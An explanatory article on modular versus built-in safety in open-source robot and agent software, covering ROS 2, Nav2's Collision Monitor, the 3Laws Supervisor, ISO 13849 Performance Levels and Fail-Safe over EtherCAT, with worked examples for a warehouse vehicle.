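# Modular versus integrated safety components in open-source robot and agent software

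## What is the difference between modular and built-in safety?

In modular safety, developers put the behaviour that keeps a machine from hurting people in a component with its own boundary and interface, which others can test, replace or remove separately from the rest of the software. In built-in safety, also called integrated safety, they write that behaviour into the planner or the core code, or train it into a model, where it has no separate boundary. Most robots and AI agents run largely on software that somebody else wrote. A company that builds a warehouse robot, for example, will usually take its navigation code, its sensor drivers and perhaps a trained vision model from public projects and add parts of its own. The choice between modular and built-in safety affects who can check the safety behaviour, who else can use it and who can take it out.

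### Four places for one rule

A 300 kg vehicle might carry goods through a warehouse at 1.5 m/s, roughly walking pace, among people on foot. If its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, it needs about 1.1 m to stop, and each tenth of a second between detecting a person and braking adds another 15 cm. The rule "do not hit anyone" can be implemented in four places on this vehicle.

One form of modular safety is a safety-rated controller, a separate device that an assessor has checked against a functional safety standard. ISO 13849, for example, grades such protection by Performance Level, from a to e. A certified laser scanner covers a zone in front of the vehicle, and when something enters the zone, the controller cuts the motors without involving the navigation software.

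An ordinary program on the navigation computer can use the same technique, comparing laser data with a zone and reducing the speed command before it reaches the motors. The open-source navigation project Nav2 offers such a program, but the program has no hard real-time safety certification, according to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*.

The planner's own code can also prevent collisions by discarding any path or speed command that leads into an obstacle. One of Nav2's path-following algorithms checks for collisions in this way. In the forum thread *RegulatedPurePursuitController detected a collision ahead but robot doesn't stop*, a respondent pointed out that the code around the algorithm also sends a zero-speed command if the algorithm keeps failing for longer than a set period. Anyone who wants to know why this robot did or did not stop has to read the control code.

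Finally, the rule can be in the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. Training can make such a model keep clear of people most of the time, but no file or line of code contains the rule.

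The safety-rated controller and the separate program are modular safety, while the planner's code and the weights are built-in safety. One vehicle can have all four. Kim and colleagues argue for modular safety because, they say, training improves typical behaviour but leaves no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. They want a "non-bypassable" check that every command must pass before it reaches the hardware. "Non-bypassable" here means only that the model cannot send a command around the check while the robot runs, so an integrator with the source code could still change the software to bypass it.

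### ROS, forks and licences

Much of the open-source practice in this field developed around the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. Work on ROS began in November 2007, according to *What Is ROS?* (Waseem, 2026), and the current generation is ROS 2. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) cites a count of over 3,000 packages and more than 1,250 companies that use them.

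A ROS robot's software consists of nodes, programs that each do one job and exchange messages over named channels called topics. On the warehouse vehicle, the planner publishes speed commands to a topic, and the motor driver subscribes to that topic and carries out the commands it receives. The driver normally doesn't check which node sent them. ROS 2's *Topics* presents this anonymity as a benefit because developers can swap publishers and subscribers "at will" without disturbing the rest of the system.

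A developer can add a safety node between the planner and the motors just by renaming a topic. The planner then publishes to a topic that the safety node reads, and the safety node publishes the checked command to the topic that the motor driver reads. The planner and driver code stays the same. The developer can remove the safety node by changing the name back.

The people who publish a package are upstream, and everyone who builds on it is downstream. The integrator is the person or company downstream that combines software and hardware from others into a working robot. The integrator often keeps a fork, a modified copy of a package that it maintains itself. According to the notes for Nav2's example start-up package, robot makers should mirror the package and modify it for their own machine. A fork does not get later upstream fixes unless someone adds them.

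An open-source licence gives anyone who receives the code legal permission to run, read, change and share it, subject to the licence's conditions. This includes permission to change the safety code. ROS 2 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, as Waseem notes, allows a company to ship the code inside a commercial robot without publishing its own code. Individual packages carry their own licences.

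The same questions arise for AI agents, which are programs in which a model, usually a language model, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task is done. The action may be a web search, a command on a computer or a robot skill. For example, a model asked for a bottle of water from the kitchen might choose "move to the kitchen" and then "grab the bottle". Developers can add a guardrail, a separate component that checks the model's inputs, plans or actions and can block them, or they can rely on the model's training. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and train them further, so downstream users can change the built-in behaviour too, by retraining the model rather than editing code.

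### How separate is separate?

A safety node with its own name may still share nearly everything with the planner. Separation is a matter of degree, and each kind of separation protects against a different failure.

Keeping the stop rule's source code separate from the planner's helps people more than it helps the running robot. An engineer can rewrite the planner without changing the stop rule, and an outsider can read the rule on its own.

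Running a safety component in its own process protects it from crashes in other processes. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 121 bugs in how parts work together, drawn from ten ROS projects. In one, Nav2's localisation node freed an old map's memory when it still needed the map to process a laser message, and the node crashed. Such a crash ends everything in the same process, including any safety node running there. A safety node doesn't necessarily have its own process; under the definition in ROS 2's *Nodes*, two nodes may share a process, have one each or run on different machines. According to ROS 2's *Composition*, whoever deploys the robot chooses between separate processes, which isolate faults, and a single process, which uses less computing power. Nav2's start-up package uses a single process by default.

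A separate processor protects against failures that cross process boundaries, such as an operating system that hangs or a computer too busy to run the safety code on time. The warehouse vehicle travels 75 cm during half a second of delay. A separate power supply keeps the safety side running if a converter on the navigation side fails. The design must also leave the vehicle in a safe state if the safety side loses power, for instance by using brakes that need power to release.

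When different people maintain the planner and its safety check, the same mistake is less likely to affect both. But Chen and colleagues point out that independent development by different teams makes faults more likely at the interfaces between components. Kim and colleagues extend the idea of independence to how models are trained. They say a guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible, because two models with the same gaps can fail on the same scene. They concede that this is hard to achieve when the guardrail is itself a large pretrained model.

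Real designs mix modular and built-in safety. Benjumea and colleagues put a stop function beside the ordinary ROS planner of a small inspection robot for nuclear sites. They wrote the function in a specialised language and used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a program, to verify that it meets its requirement. Its logic and language are well separated from the planner's, but both read the same topic of laser scans, which one ROS package derives from one sensor. If that package stalls, neither receives new scans. The verification also doesn't cover ROS's messaging layer.

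### Audit, reuse and removal

How much this difference matters depends on what someone wants to do with the safety behaviour. An outsider, such as a regulator or researcher, wants to find it and check what it does. Another project wants to reuse it. An integrator may want to remove it, and how long that takes matters for the safety of everyone near the robot.

Modular safety starts with an advantage on the first two counts. A separate safety node gives an auditor a fairly short program with defined inputs and outputs. If safety is built into the planner, the auditor has to work through the planner's code. If it is built into model weights, the auditor can do little except test the model, because the weights can't be read as rules.

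*ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) gives a good example of reuse. In simulation, its monitor intercepts requests to the standard ROS 2 packages for driving a robot's base and moving its arm, and checks each request before forwarding it. The rules are invariants, conditions that must hold at every moment, and they cover the base and arm together. Neither package has the full state of the robot, so neither is well suited to checking such rules. The monitor requires no changes to the packages' source code.

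A verified safety rule still can't be reused on every robot. The stop function in *Safe-ROS* acts when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The warehouse vehicle covers 5 cm in a thirtieth of a second, so the same rule would not prevent injuries there.

One team can add a modular safety check without changing the packages around it, but another team can remove it just as quietly, and every other function will keep working. Built-in safety tends to be harder to remove. Taking obstacle checks out of a planner, for example, can mean editing and rebuilding code that other functions rely on. This entanglement also makes the checks harder to audit or reuse in other projects.

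Modular safety components tend to be easier to remove or disable than built-in ones, but there are exceptions. A safety-rated controller with its own wiring is modular but still awkward to remove, because someone has to open the cabinet. A built-in check with an on/off setting is as easy to disable as any node.

### Three ways to lose a safety component

Integrators sometimes disable a safety component by choice. In March 2018 a Volvo under the control of Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but the crash investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* states that its collision avoidance systems were not active. Uber had disabled the factory braking whenever its own system drove, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the preliminary findings. Uber's system also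 did no emergency braking while it was in control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on the human driver to intervene, but its system had no function for alerting the driver. Uber may have switched off Volvo's braking because two systems that can both brake a car may work against each other. The case shows that an integrator may switch off a working safeguard, but it tells us little about open-source practice because Uber's software was proprietary, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

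Removal by accident needs no motive. The safety node simply never starts. Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, analysed 228 questions from a developers' forum and found 50 kinds of mistake, among them missing nodes and start-up files that leave out a needed subsystem. Often the robot gives no meaningful error. (Forum questions show which mistakes people make; they cannot give a rate per robot.)

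An upgrade can also stop a safety component from working. In the development version of Nav2 in late 2026, launching the navigation file by itself leaves its servers unconfigured, according to Nav2's *Lyrical to M-Turtle*. One central manager now activates the nodes on a list, and integrators have to add their own nodes to it. A safety node that depends on this manager and is missing from the list will be present but won't work.

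The effect of a missing safety node depends on how the node is connected. If every speed command has to pass through it, the motors receive no commands when it is missing, so the vehicle doesn't move and someone notices within a minute. If the node only monitors the vehicle and stops it when necessary, the vehicle drives normally without it, and nobody sees a problem until the vehicle fails to stop for a person.

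Loss of effect is harder to spot, because the component is still running but no longer controls anything. A one-character slip can cause it, as in Canelas and colleagues' example of a subscriber that waits for data on "imu/data" while the sensor publishes to "imu_data". Of the 121 bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, 23 (19%) came from misconfigured nodes, names or connections. Incompatible communication settings between two nodes can also block messages, and *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (2025) points out that these show up only once communication begins. The planner may also keep publishing directly to the motors' topic alongside the safety node, so that the motors receive both checked and unchecked commands. For this reason, Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* requires the monitor to be last in the chain of speed commands.

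Built-in safety can fail too. Chen and colleagues describe a bug in MoveIt 2, the standard ROS package for planning arm movements, in which the shapes needed for collision checking never reached the planner's model of the scene, so the robot could hit obstacles. The new version of Nav2 renames several settings for the robot's recovery movements, including how far ahead in time the code looks for collisions. A configuration file with the old names still loads, but the default values apply without warning. A list of the robot's running nodes would not have revealed either fault.

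## How do ROS robots separate safety from navigation?

Nav2 has both integrated and modular safety components. Its planning and path-following code steers around obstacles on a map, and a separate node, the Collision Monitor, checks the speed commands that this code produces. The planning code is meant to handle most situations, while the monitor is meant for obstacles that appear suddenly or approach so fast that the robot has to stop at once.

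Alexey Merzlyakov at Samsung Research wrote the monitor. Steve Macenski announced it in *Collision Monitor for Emergency-Stopping* as an open-source version of the logic in safety-certified sensors and controllers, for people "not willing to spend $10,000". It offers less assurance than those devices because it runs on the robot's ordinary processor and, according to the project, has no hard real-time safety certification. A hard real-time system guarantees an answer by a deadline. The monitor typically takes 4 to 5 ms to check a laser scan of 360 points and up to 21 ms for a depth image of 24,000 points, but it can take longer on an overloaded computer.

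### From a speed command to the motors

The monitor is a safety filter, a component that checks each command and changes only those that would break a safety limit. When a speed command arrives, the monitor collects the latest readings from the sensors the integrator has listed, such as laser scanners, depth cameras or sonar. It converts the readings into points around the robot and counts the points inside each zone. If no zone requires a change, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the most restrictive zone and publishes the reduced command to `cmd_vel`, the topic that the motor driver reads. The monitor works without the planned path or the costmap, the grid in which Nav2 records obstacles.

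Integrators define the zones as circles or polygons in a configuration file, or let another node send the shape while the robot runs. Nav2's Jazzy release added sets of polygons that the monitor switches between according to speed, so the zone can be longer at 1.0 m/s than at 0.5 m/s. Each zone has one of four actions.

| Action | What the monitor does, with default settings | A command of 1.0 m/s becomes |
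|---|---|---|
| Stop | Sets all speeds to zero | 0 m/s |
| Slowdown | Multiplies the command by 0.5 | 0.5 m/s |
| Limit | Caps speed at 0.5 m/s and turning at 0.5 radians per second | 0.5 m/s |
| Approach | Slows the robot so that a collision is at least 2.0 s away | 0.6 m/s, if the obstacle is 1.2 m ahead |

The figure in the last row comes from a short calculation. At 1.0 m/s, a robot whose front edge is 1.2 m from an obstacle would hit it in 1.2 s, which is less than the required 2.0 s. The code in Nav2's *collision_monitor_node.cpp* (2022) multiplies the command by the predicted time divided by the required time:

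1.0 m/s × (1.2 s ÷ 2.0 s) = 0.6 m/s

At 0.6 m/s the robot needs exactly 2.0 s to cover 1.2 m, so the code agrees with the documentation. The path-following code may go on asking for 1.0 m/s. When 0.6 m remain, the monitor allows 0.3 m/s. On a straight line the requested speed cancels out, and the robot may go no faster than the remaining distance divided by 2 s. It therefore slows more and more gently as it nears the obstacle. (The monitor predicts movement in steps of 0.1 s, so the real figures are slightly coarser.)

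This formula does not account for braking distance. The warehouse vehicle from the previous section travels at 1.5 m/s and needs about 1.1 m to stop. With the default setting of 2.0 s, the monitor starts to slow it 3 m from an obstacle, which is more than enough room. With 0.5 s, which the documentation also lists as a possible setting, the monitor would start to slow it only 0.75 m away, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at almost 0.9 m/s even if every part of the system responded instantly. The fixed zones also need to be sized for the vehicle's stopping distance. In Nav2's tutorial, the stop zone reaches 0.4 m forward from the robot's reference point and the slowdown zone 0.6 m, both far too short for this vehicle.

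Sensor settings can matter as much as zone size. By default, a zone needs four points before it triggers, which keeps stray reflections from stopping the robot. A scanner with 360 points per turn has one beam per degree, so only about two beams hit a 10 cm wide shin at 3 m. Four beams hit it at roughly 1.4 m, which is just 0.3 m more than the warehouse vehicle's braking distance. With a depth camera, the monitor by default uses only points between 5 and 50 cm above the floor, so it would miss a load that sticks out of a shelf at chest height.

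### When a sensor goes silent

Software can mistake a broken laser scanner for an empty warehouse, since neither produces obstacle points. The current monitor therefore checks the age of each sensor's data and stops the robot if a sensor has sent nothing new for longer than `source_timeout` (2.0 s by default). It also stops the robot if it can't determine where the readings lie relative to the robot.

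The warehouse vehicle covers 3 m in 2 s and then needs another 1.1 m to brake. During the gap, the monitor uses the last scan, shifting its points to account for the robot's movement, and it can't detect anyone who has stepped into the way since. Nav2's example configuration gives the laser scanner a stricter limit of 0.2 s, or 0.3 m of travel, while the tutorial sets 5.0 s, or 7.5 m. A value of zero turns the check off.

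Older robots may not have this protection. In the Humble version of Nav2's *collision_monitor_node.cpp* (2022), the monitor collects whatever points are available and then processes the zones. No code there stops the robot when a sensor stops sending data, so the monitor can't distinguish a dead scanner from open floor. Nav2 was still updating the Humble branch in June 2026. When Macenski announced the monitor, he reported that its tests covered 97% of the code. High coverage is a good sign, but it only measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it can't reveal a missing check.

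The monitor acts only when a command arrives, so it sends nothing if the planning code crashes while the motors are still carrying out the last command. It also stops publishing after it has sent zero speed for 1 s, so that a standing robot can go to sleep or another system can move it away from the obstacle. In both cases the motor driver needs its own timeout to stop the robot or keep it still.

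The same package contains a second node, the Collision Detector, which watches zones the same way but never changes a speed command. It publishes a message that another node can use to flash a light or sound an alarm. When sensor data stops, it only displays a warning, according to Nav2's *Collision Detector Node*. An auditor who finds the package on a robot still has to check which of the two nodes is running.

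### Avoidance inside the navigation code

Nav2's built-in avoidance starts from the costmap, a grid whose cells each have a value from 0 to 255. A value of 254 marks an obstacle, 253 marks a place so close to an obstacle that the robot's body would touch it, and 255 marks an unknown area. According to PAL Robotics' *controller_server*, the controller server contains the costmap around the robot and runs the path-following algorithm.

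The algorithms use the grid differently. DWB and MPPI, two of the more advanced ones, simulate many short movements, penalise those that pass close to obstacles and reject those that would hit one. They can leave the planned path to get around a pallet. Simpler path followers such as Regulated Pure Pursuit check their intended movement and stop the robot if it would lead to a collision.

The avoidance built into the path-following code can find a way around the pallet because it has the robot's destination. The monitor can only slow or stop the robot, so a robot that relied on it alone would sit in front of the pallet until somebody moved it. With a good planner, the robot also seldom comes close enough to trigger a zone, so people have less reason to switch the monitor off.

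The monitor still works when the navigation code is wrong or misconfigured. A costmap may clear a cell that still contains an obstacle, or an integrator may set the penalty for passing close to people too low, but neither mistake affects the monitor because it uses fresh sensor readings and its own zones. It also checks joystick commands, which bypass the path-following code, provided they pass through the monitor's input topic.

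The two layers usually share sensors, though. Clearpath Robotics, which makes mobile robots, warns that some lidars can't detect an obstacle very close to the robot because their minimum range extends beyond the robot's outline, so neither layer would detect it. A 20 cm error in the scanner's configured mounting position shifts every obstacle by 20 cm in both layers. The layers also share a computer, an operating system and, by default, a process. Nav2's *bringup_launch.py* (2018) can restart nodes after a crash, but this option is off by default and works only when the nodes run in separate processes.

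Some settings make the monitor more dependent on the navigation layer. An approach zone takes the robot's outline from a topic that the costmap publishes, unless the integrator enters the outline by hand. If the outline never arrives, the monitor skips the zone and lets the command through. The current version can also use a costmap as its source of obstacles. Nav2's documentation warns about this option because the monitor normally bypasses the costmap to react quickly to fresh data. If the local costmap is its only source, the monitor will miss any obstacle that the costmap has wrongly cleared, so the separate safety node loses much of the independence that made it worth adding.

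### Adding the monitor or leaving it out

Integrators connect the monitor in a launch file, a script that starts the robot's nodes and can rename their topics. In the tutorial's set-up, the monitor comes after the velocity smoother, a node that evens out sudden changes in speed. The original launch file renames the smoother's output to `cmd_vel`, which sends it directly to the motors. The integrator deletes that renaming so that the smoother publishes to `cmd_vel_smoothed`, which the monitor reads.

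The renaming appears twice in the file, once for nodes in separate processes and once for the default single-process mode. If an integrator deletes only the first, the robot will drive normally in the default mode but without collision checks. The monitor will still appear in the list of running nodes, but it will receive no commands. Other mistakes are safer because the robot doesn't move. For example, the monitor's default input topic was `cmd_vel_raw` before the Jazzy release, and if an integrator upgrades but keeps publishing to that topic, no commands reach the motors.

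An integrator can leave the monitor out by removing it from the launch file and from the list of nodes that Nav2 manages, and having the smoother publish to `cmd_vel` again. This is necessary for a GPS-guided robot with no obstacle sensors, which gains nothing from the monitor. The monitor treats an empty list of sensors as an error, and Nav2's default start-up then aborts.

Integrators can also switch the monitor off without removing it. Any node can call its on/off service while the robot runs, which is intended for cases such as a docked robot whose stop zone contains the dock. While off, the monitor ignores its zones and passes commands through, but the robot still stops if a sensor stops sending data. The monitor stays off until another call turns it on, so a docking program that crashes halfway can leave the robot without collision checks. Integrators can also disable single zones and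 sensors during operation. A respondent in GitHub's *Select the observation sources used with each polygon* mentions a forklift whose load blocks a sensor. The monitor does not apply its timeout to a disabled sensor, so missing data from that sensor won't stop the robot.

When Nav2 first introduced the Collision Monitor, its example start-up package didn't include it, so integrators had to add it themselves, according to Nav2's *Humble to Iron*. Later versions start it by default, so leaving it out now takes a deliberate edit, though the reason may have little to do with safety. zeulewan's *Nav2 (Autonomous Navigation)* describes a simulation project whose software container lacked a package that the standard launch file needs. The project's custom launch file leaves out the node that depends on that package, along with the Collision Monitor and the docking server.

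One simulation project can't show how many working robots lack the monitor or run it with zones that are too short. Counting them would require the launch and configuration files of robots in service, which Nav2's licence allows companies to keep private.

### Replacing the monitor with the 3Laws Supervisor

3Laws Robotics sells a component called the Supervisor that can replace the monitor. Like the monitor, it sits between the navigation code and the motors and checks each command against sensor data. It can also change the robot's direction, so the robot steers past an obstacle if there is room and otherwise stops.

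Nav2's tutorial on the Supervisor recommends it as an addition to the monitor "rather than a strict replacement", but also describes how to use it alone. To use both, the integrator places the Supervisor after the velocity smoother and changes one line of the monitor's configuration so that the monitor reads `cmd_vel_supervised`. To use the Supervisor alone, the integrator has it publish directly to `cmd_vel`. The rest of the robot's software receives the same kind of message either way.

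Replacing the monitor with the Supervisor still requires a change to the navigation settings. Regulated Pure Pursuit would abandon the journey as soon as it predicted a collision, before the Supervisor could steer around the obstacle. Integrators following the tutorial therefore turn off the algorithm's own check with `use_collision_detection: False`. If they later remove the Supervisor because the licence has run out, and reconnect the topics but forget to restore this setting, nothing between the planned path and the motors will check for obstacles.

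The two components can also conflict. When the Supervisor pushes the robot off its path to avoid a pallet, a simple path follower steers it back toward the path and the pallet, so the Supervisor has to stop the robot. The tutorial recommends pairing the Supervisor with a planner that can find a new route. For cheap laser scanners, it also suggests treating a missing reading as an infinite distance. This avoids false stops, but dark surfaces that don't return the beam then count as free space.

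Outsiders can inspect the monitor's source code, but 3Laws distributes the Supervisor as compiled software that needs a licence key. The free version is only for research and early-stage startups. The Open Navigation team wrote the tutorial with sponsorship from 3Laws and describes the opinions in it as independent. The tutorial's claims of fewer stoppages and higher throughput are unproven, because they are based on video demonstrations, with no measured rates of collisions or stops.

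### Limits and permissions near the motors

The monitor protects only against commands that pass through it. Two other parts of ROS 2 can help with commands that don't.

ros2_control is a framework that many robots use to turn speed commands into instructions for individual motors. Its controller for two-wheeled bases can cap speed and acceleration. The cap comes after `cmd_vel`, so it applies to every node that publishes there, including one that bypasses the monitor. If an integrator capped the warehouse vehicle at 0.5 m/s, its braking distance would fall from 1.1 m to about 13 cm. The controller also stops the wheels when no command has arrived for a set time, half a second by default, and so covers the crash that the monitor can't handle. But it has no information about obstacles, and would drive into a person at 0.5 m/s. It isn't a certified stop function, and it has no speed cap until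 the integrator sets one.

SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, can prevent the bypass. Topics are normally open to any node, but with SROS2 the integrator gives each process a cryptographic identity and a signed file that lists the topics it may publish to or read. If only the monitor's process has permission to publish to `cmd_vel`, the motor driver won't accept commands from any other process. With the tutorial's half-finished launch file, the robot would then stay still instead of driving unchecked. The same files can restrict who may call the monitor's on/off service.

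This protection is off by default. SROS2 normally assigns permissions to a whole process, and Nav2 usually runs the monitor and the path-following code in the same one, so both are allowed to publish to `cmd_vel`. To restrict that permission to the monitor, the integrator has to move it into its own process. SROS2 also can't stop the integrator, who holds the signing key, from giving any other process the same permission.

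## What does a safety-rated controller add to ROS?

A safety-rated controller does much the same job as Nav2's Collision Monitor, but it has documented limits on how often the stop may fail, and it can still stop the motors if ROS has crashed.

In *Sécurité fonctionnelle en robotique industrielle avec ROS 2*, presented at the ROSCon France conference, Bednarczyk and Doisy (2026) explained how to combine such a controller with ROS 2. Their example robot works among people in a warehouse and has the same weight and speed as the vehicle in the earlier sections. They point out that assessors certify each safety function separately, for instance "stop before hitting a person ahead", rather than the robot as a whole. Each function has its own required Performance Level.

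### From injury to Performance Level

ISO 13849 derives the required level from three judgements about an accident. Severity is S1 for a slight injury that heals and S2 for a serious injury or death. Exposure is F1 if people are in danger seldom or briefly and F2 if they are in danger often or for long. Avoidability is P1 if a person can escape under certain conditions and P2 if escape is hardly possible.

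*Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute IFA, gives thresholds for these judgements. An injury that keeps someone off work for more than two days suggests S2. If people enter the danger area more than once every 15 minutes, exposure should be rated F2.

A frontal collision with a 300 kg robot can break bones or kill, so its severity is S2. People cross the robot's path all day (F2), but they can usually see it coming and step aside (P1). For this combination, the standard's risk graph, a decision tree, gives PL d. The result would be PL c if people were rarely exposed, and PL e if they had no realistic chance of escape.

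The avoidability rating is open to dispute. Hauke and colleagues reproduce a table from the 2023 edition of the standard that points to P2 for anything moving faster than about 1 m/s, in which case the robot would need PL e. Yet they choose P1 for their own example of a driverless vehicle moving at 3 to 5 km/h (up to 1.4 m/s), because such vehicles usually drive in large halls where people have room to get out of the way.

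Warehouse vehicles fall under a more specific standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks and lists autonomous mobile robots as an example (ISO, 2023). Person detection and brake control must each reach at least PL d, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021).

An integrator can't justify a lower required safety level by capping the speed in ROS. The avoidability rating has to be based on the highest speed the machine could physically reach, because an ordinary speed limit in the control software might also fail. A speed limit that is itself a safety function may count toward a lower level.

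### One dangerous failure in 114 years

Each Performance Level corresponds to a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working when needed, even if no one is in the way to be injured.

The ranges below come from Hauke and colleagues. The last column converts the upper limit into years of continuous operation.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
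|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

A company that ran 100 robots around the clock, each at the limit for PL d, could expect one such failure about every 14 months. (Bednarczyk and Doisy's slides give the lower end of each range as the maximum for PL b to e, which makes these levels look three to ten times stricter than they are. They also rate an unexpected start during maintenance as PL d, where the risk graph gives PL c for the same three judgements.)

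Designers usually reach PL d with two channels, for example two processors that can each cut the power to the motors. If one channel fails, the other still stops the robot. The controller keeps testing itself to detect a fault in one channel before the other fails too. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect, weighted by how often each failure occurs.

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, the English version of the guide's previous edition, calculate this for a light barrier that cuts a motor when a person breaks its beam. The controller regularly switches the lamp off for a moment and checks that the barrier reacts as if somebody were standing there. With illustrative component data, the barrier has 11.52 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the test detects 10.57 of them:

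diagnostic coverage = 10.57 ÷ 11.52 ≈ 92%

The standard treats 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. Nav2's Collision Monitor has no comparable test. Its timeout detects a scanner that has stopped sending data, but not one that keeps sending new scans that wrongly show an empty room.

Two channels help less if a single cause, such as overheating or a bug in shared code, can disable both. The standard therefore requires measures against common causes and rules for developing the software, so a low hardware failure rate isn't enough to achieve a Performance Level.

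The calculation has to cover the whole chain from sensor to motor drive. Engineers add up the parts' failure rates, so a chain can have a lower performance level (PL) than any part in it. If a scanner, a controller and a drive each had 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, each would fall within PL d, but the chain would have 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL c.

A ROS node in the middle of this chain would have no failure rate to add. The computer it runs on would also be a problem. According to Hauke and colleagues, a single channel without regular tests can't exceed PL b unless it uses "well-tried" components, and the standard doesn't count microprocessors as well-tried because they can fail in too many unpredictable ways.

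A high Performance Level doesn't mean that the robot will stop in time. A PL e controller would still let the warehouse vehicle hit someone if its stop zone were as short as the one in Nav2's tutorial. ISO 3691-4 partly addresses this problem. According to TÜV Rheinland, it requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, whereas the older European standard only required the detection system to generate a stop signal. ISO 3691-4 does not cover people who step into the truck's path from the side.

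### Cutting torque, braking and limiting speed

Motor drives for industrial machines often have standard safety functions built in. The simplest is Safe Torque Off (STO), which prevents the motor from producing torque. STO doesn't brake the motor, so a vehicle without mechanical brakes would keep rolling. Bednarczyk and Doisy's design has a brake for each motor and uses STO when a collision is imminent.

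Safe Stop 1 (SS1) slows the motor under control and then applies STO. Hauke and colleagues' 2019 guide describes two versions. In one, the safety side monitors the deceleration and applies STO once the motor has stopped. In the other, it simply applies STO after a set time.

The choice matters if the drive fails to slow down when commanded. The warehouse vehicle needs 1.5 s to brake from 1.5 m/s, so an integrator might set the timer to 1.5 s. If the drive stayed at full speed, the vehicle would travel 2.25 m before STO took effect and the mechanical brakes closed, then another 1.1 m if those brakes were as strong as normal braking. A controller that monitors deceleration would detect the fault almost immediately.

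Safely Limited Speed (SLS) lets the robot keep driving but prevents it from exceeding a speed limit. Bednarczyk and Doisy use it in areas that robots and people share. Their design gives each motor a second encoder, a sensor that measures its rotation, so a single faulty encoder won't necessarily hide excessive speed. The speed cap in ros2_control has the same purpose as SLS, but the software that applies it may itself have failed.

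A safe speed limit is most useful where the robot can't rely on detecting people. In one case reproduced by TÜV Rheinland, ISO 3691-4 limits a truck to 0.3 m/s when its detection of people is switched off, even with half a metre of clearance on all sides. At that speed, the warehouse vehicle would stop within 5 cm.

### A stop signal on an untrusted network

Safety controllers traditionally have their own wiring. Fail-Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE) replaces most of it by sending safety messages over the same cable as ordinary motor commands. EtherCAT is an industrial network based on Ethernet. On a ROS 2 robot, the navigation computer can run it through the open-source driver ethercat_driver_ros2.

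In Bednarczyk and Doisy's design, the safety laser scanner switches a pair of outputs to the safety controller when a person enters the stop zone. The controller then has to get the stop command to the motor drives. The scanner's distance measurements go separately to the navigation computer, where ROS can use them for planning.

ICube Robotics' *FSoE (Fail-Safe over EtherCAT)* describes how the controller sends a drive the command to cut torque. The controller packs the command into a safety message of at least 6 bytes inside an ordinary EtherCAT frame. The ROS driver follows a configuration file to copy the message from the controller's part of the frame to the drive's part, without needing to interpret it. The drive checks the message, cuts the torque itself and sends a reply.

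Engineers call this arrangement a black channel. They assume that anything between the two safety devices, including the ROS computer, may lose or damage messages, so they design both devices to detect when this happens.

| What goes wrong on the way | How the receiving device notices |
|---|---|
| The network changes part of a message | A checksum doesn't match the data |
| An old message arrives again | Its sequence number is out of date |
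| A message reaches the wrong drive | Its connection ID is wrong |
| Messages stop arriving | A watchdog timer runs out |

If the watchdog times out, the drive enters its safe state. A crash of the whole navigation computer therefore stops the vehicle. With a watchdog of 0.1 s, the vehicle would travel 15 cm before the stop began. If only the planning code crashes, the driver keeps copying safety messages and the watchdog never times out, so the robot still needs the command timeout in ros2_control.

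With this design, an overloaded computer that copies messages late will stop a robot that was in no danger. An integrator who is tired of such stops may lengthen the watchdog timeout, which lets the vehicle travel further after communication fails.

The checksums also protect only against accidental errors. FSoE is an open technology, so someone who controls the navigation computer could in principle learn the protocol and calculate valid checksums for a false message. Preventing that takes ordinary computer security, such as restricting who can log in and change the driver.

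The ROS driver needs no safety certificate in this layout, because a separate device makes the safety decisions. ICube Robotics also describes a centralised version, in which the computer that runs the EtherCAT network would make those decisions and would need certification. The ROS driver doesn't support this version.

### Why not a ROS safety node?

Under Bednarczyk and Doisy's rule, ROS 2 may request a safety function, observe its state and adapt to it, but never implement it. For example, a ROS node may request a Safe Stop 1 from the safety controller, or read that the controller has limited the speed and plan a slower route. On a later slide, they claim that ROS 2 can't influence the safety state at all. This conflicts with letting it request a stop, unless they mean that ROS 2 may request more protection but can't cancel or weaken any.

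Their reason is that nobody has established how often ROS 2 fails, so a software fault could prevent the stop. A better safety node wouldn't solve this, because even a short, correct node receives its data through ROS's client library and messaging layer and depends on the operating system to run it on time. An assessor would want evidence for all of this software, and most of it comes from people who never had to produce such evidence.

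Careful design can reduce the amount of software that needs evidence. For example, the motors could run only while they keep receiving fresh permission from a safety node. If ROS hangs or loses messages, the permission expires and the robot stops. But ROS could still deliver a permission with the wrong timestamp, or the node could work from an old scan that looks new. Someone would have to show that ROS can't alter the timing information undetected, and that stopping is always safe for this robot.

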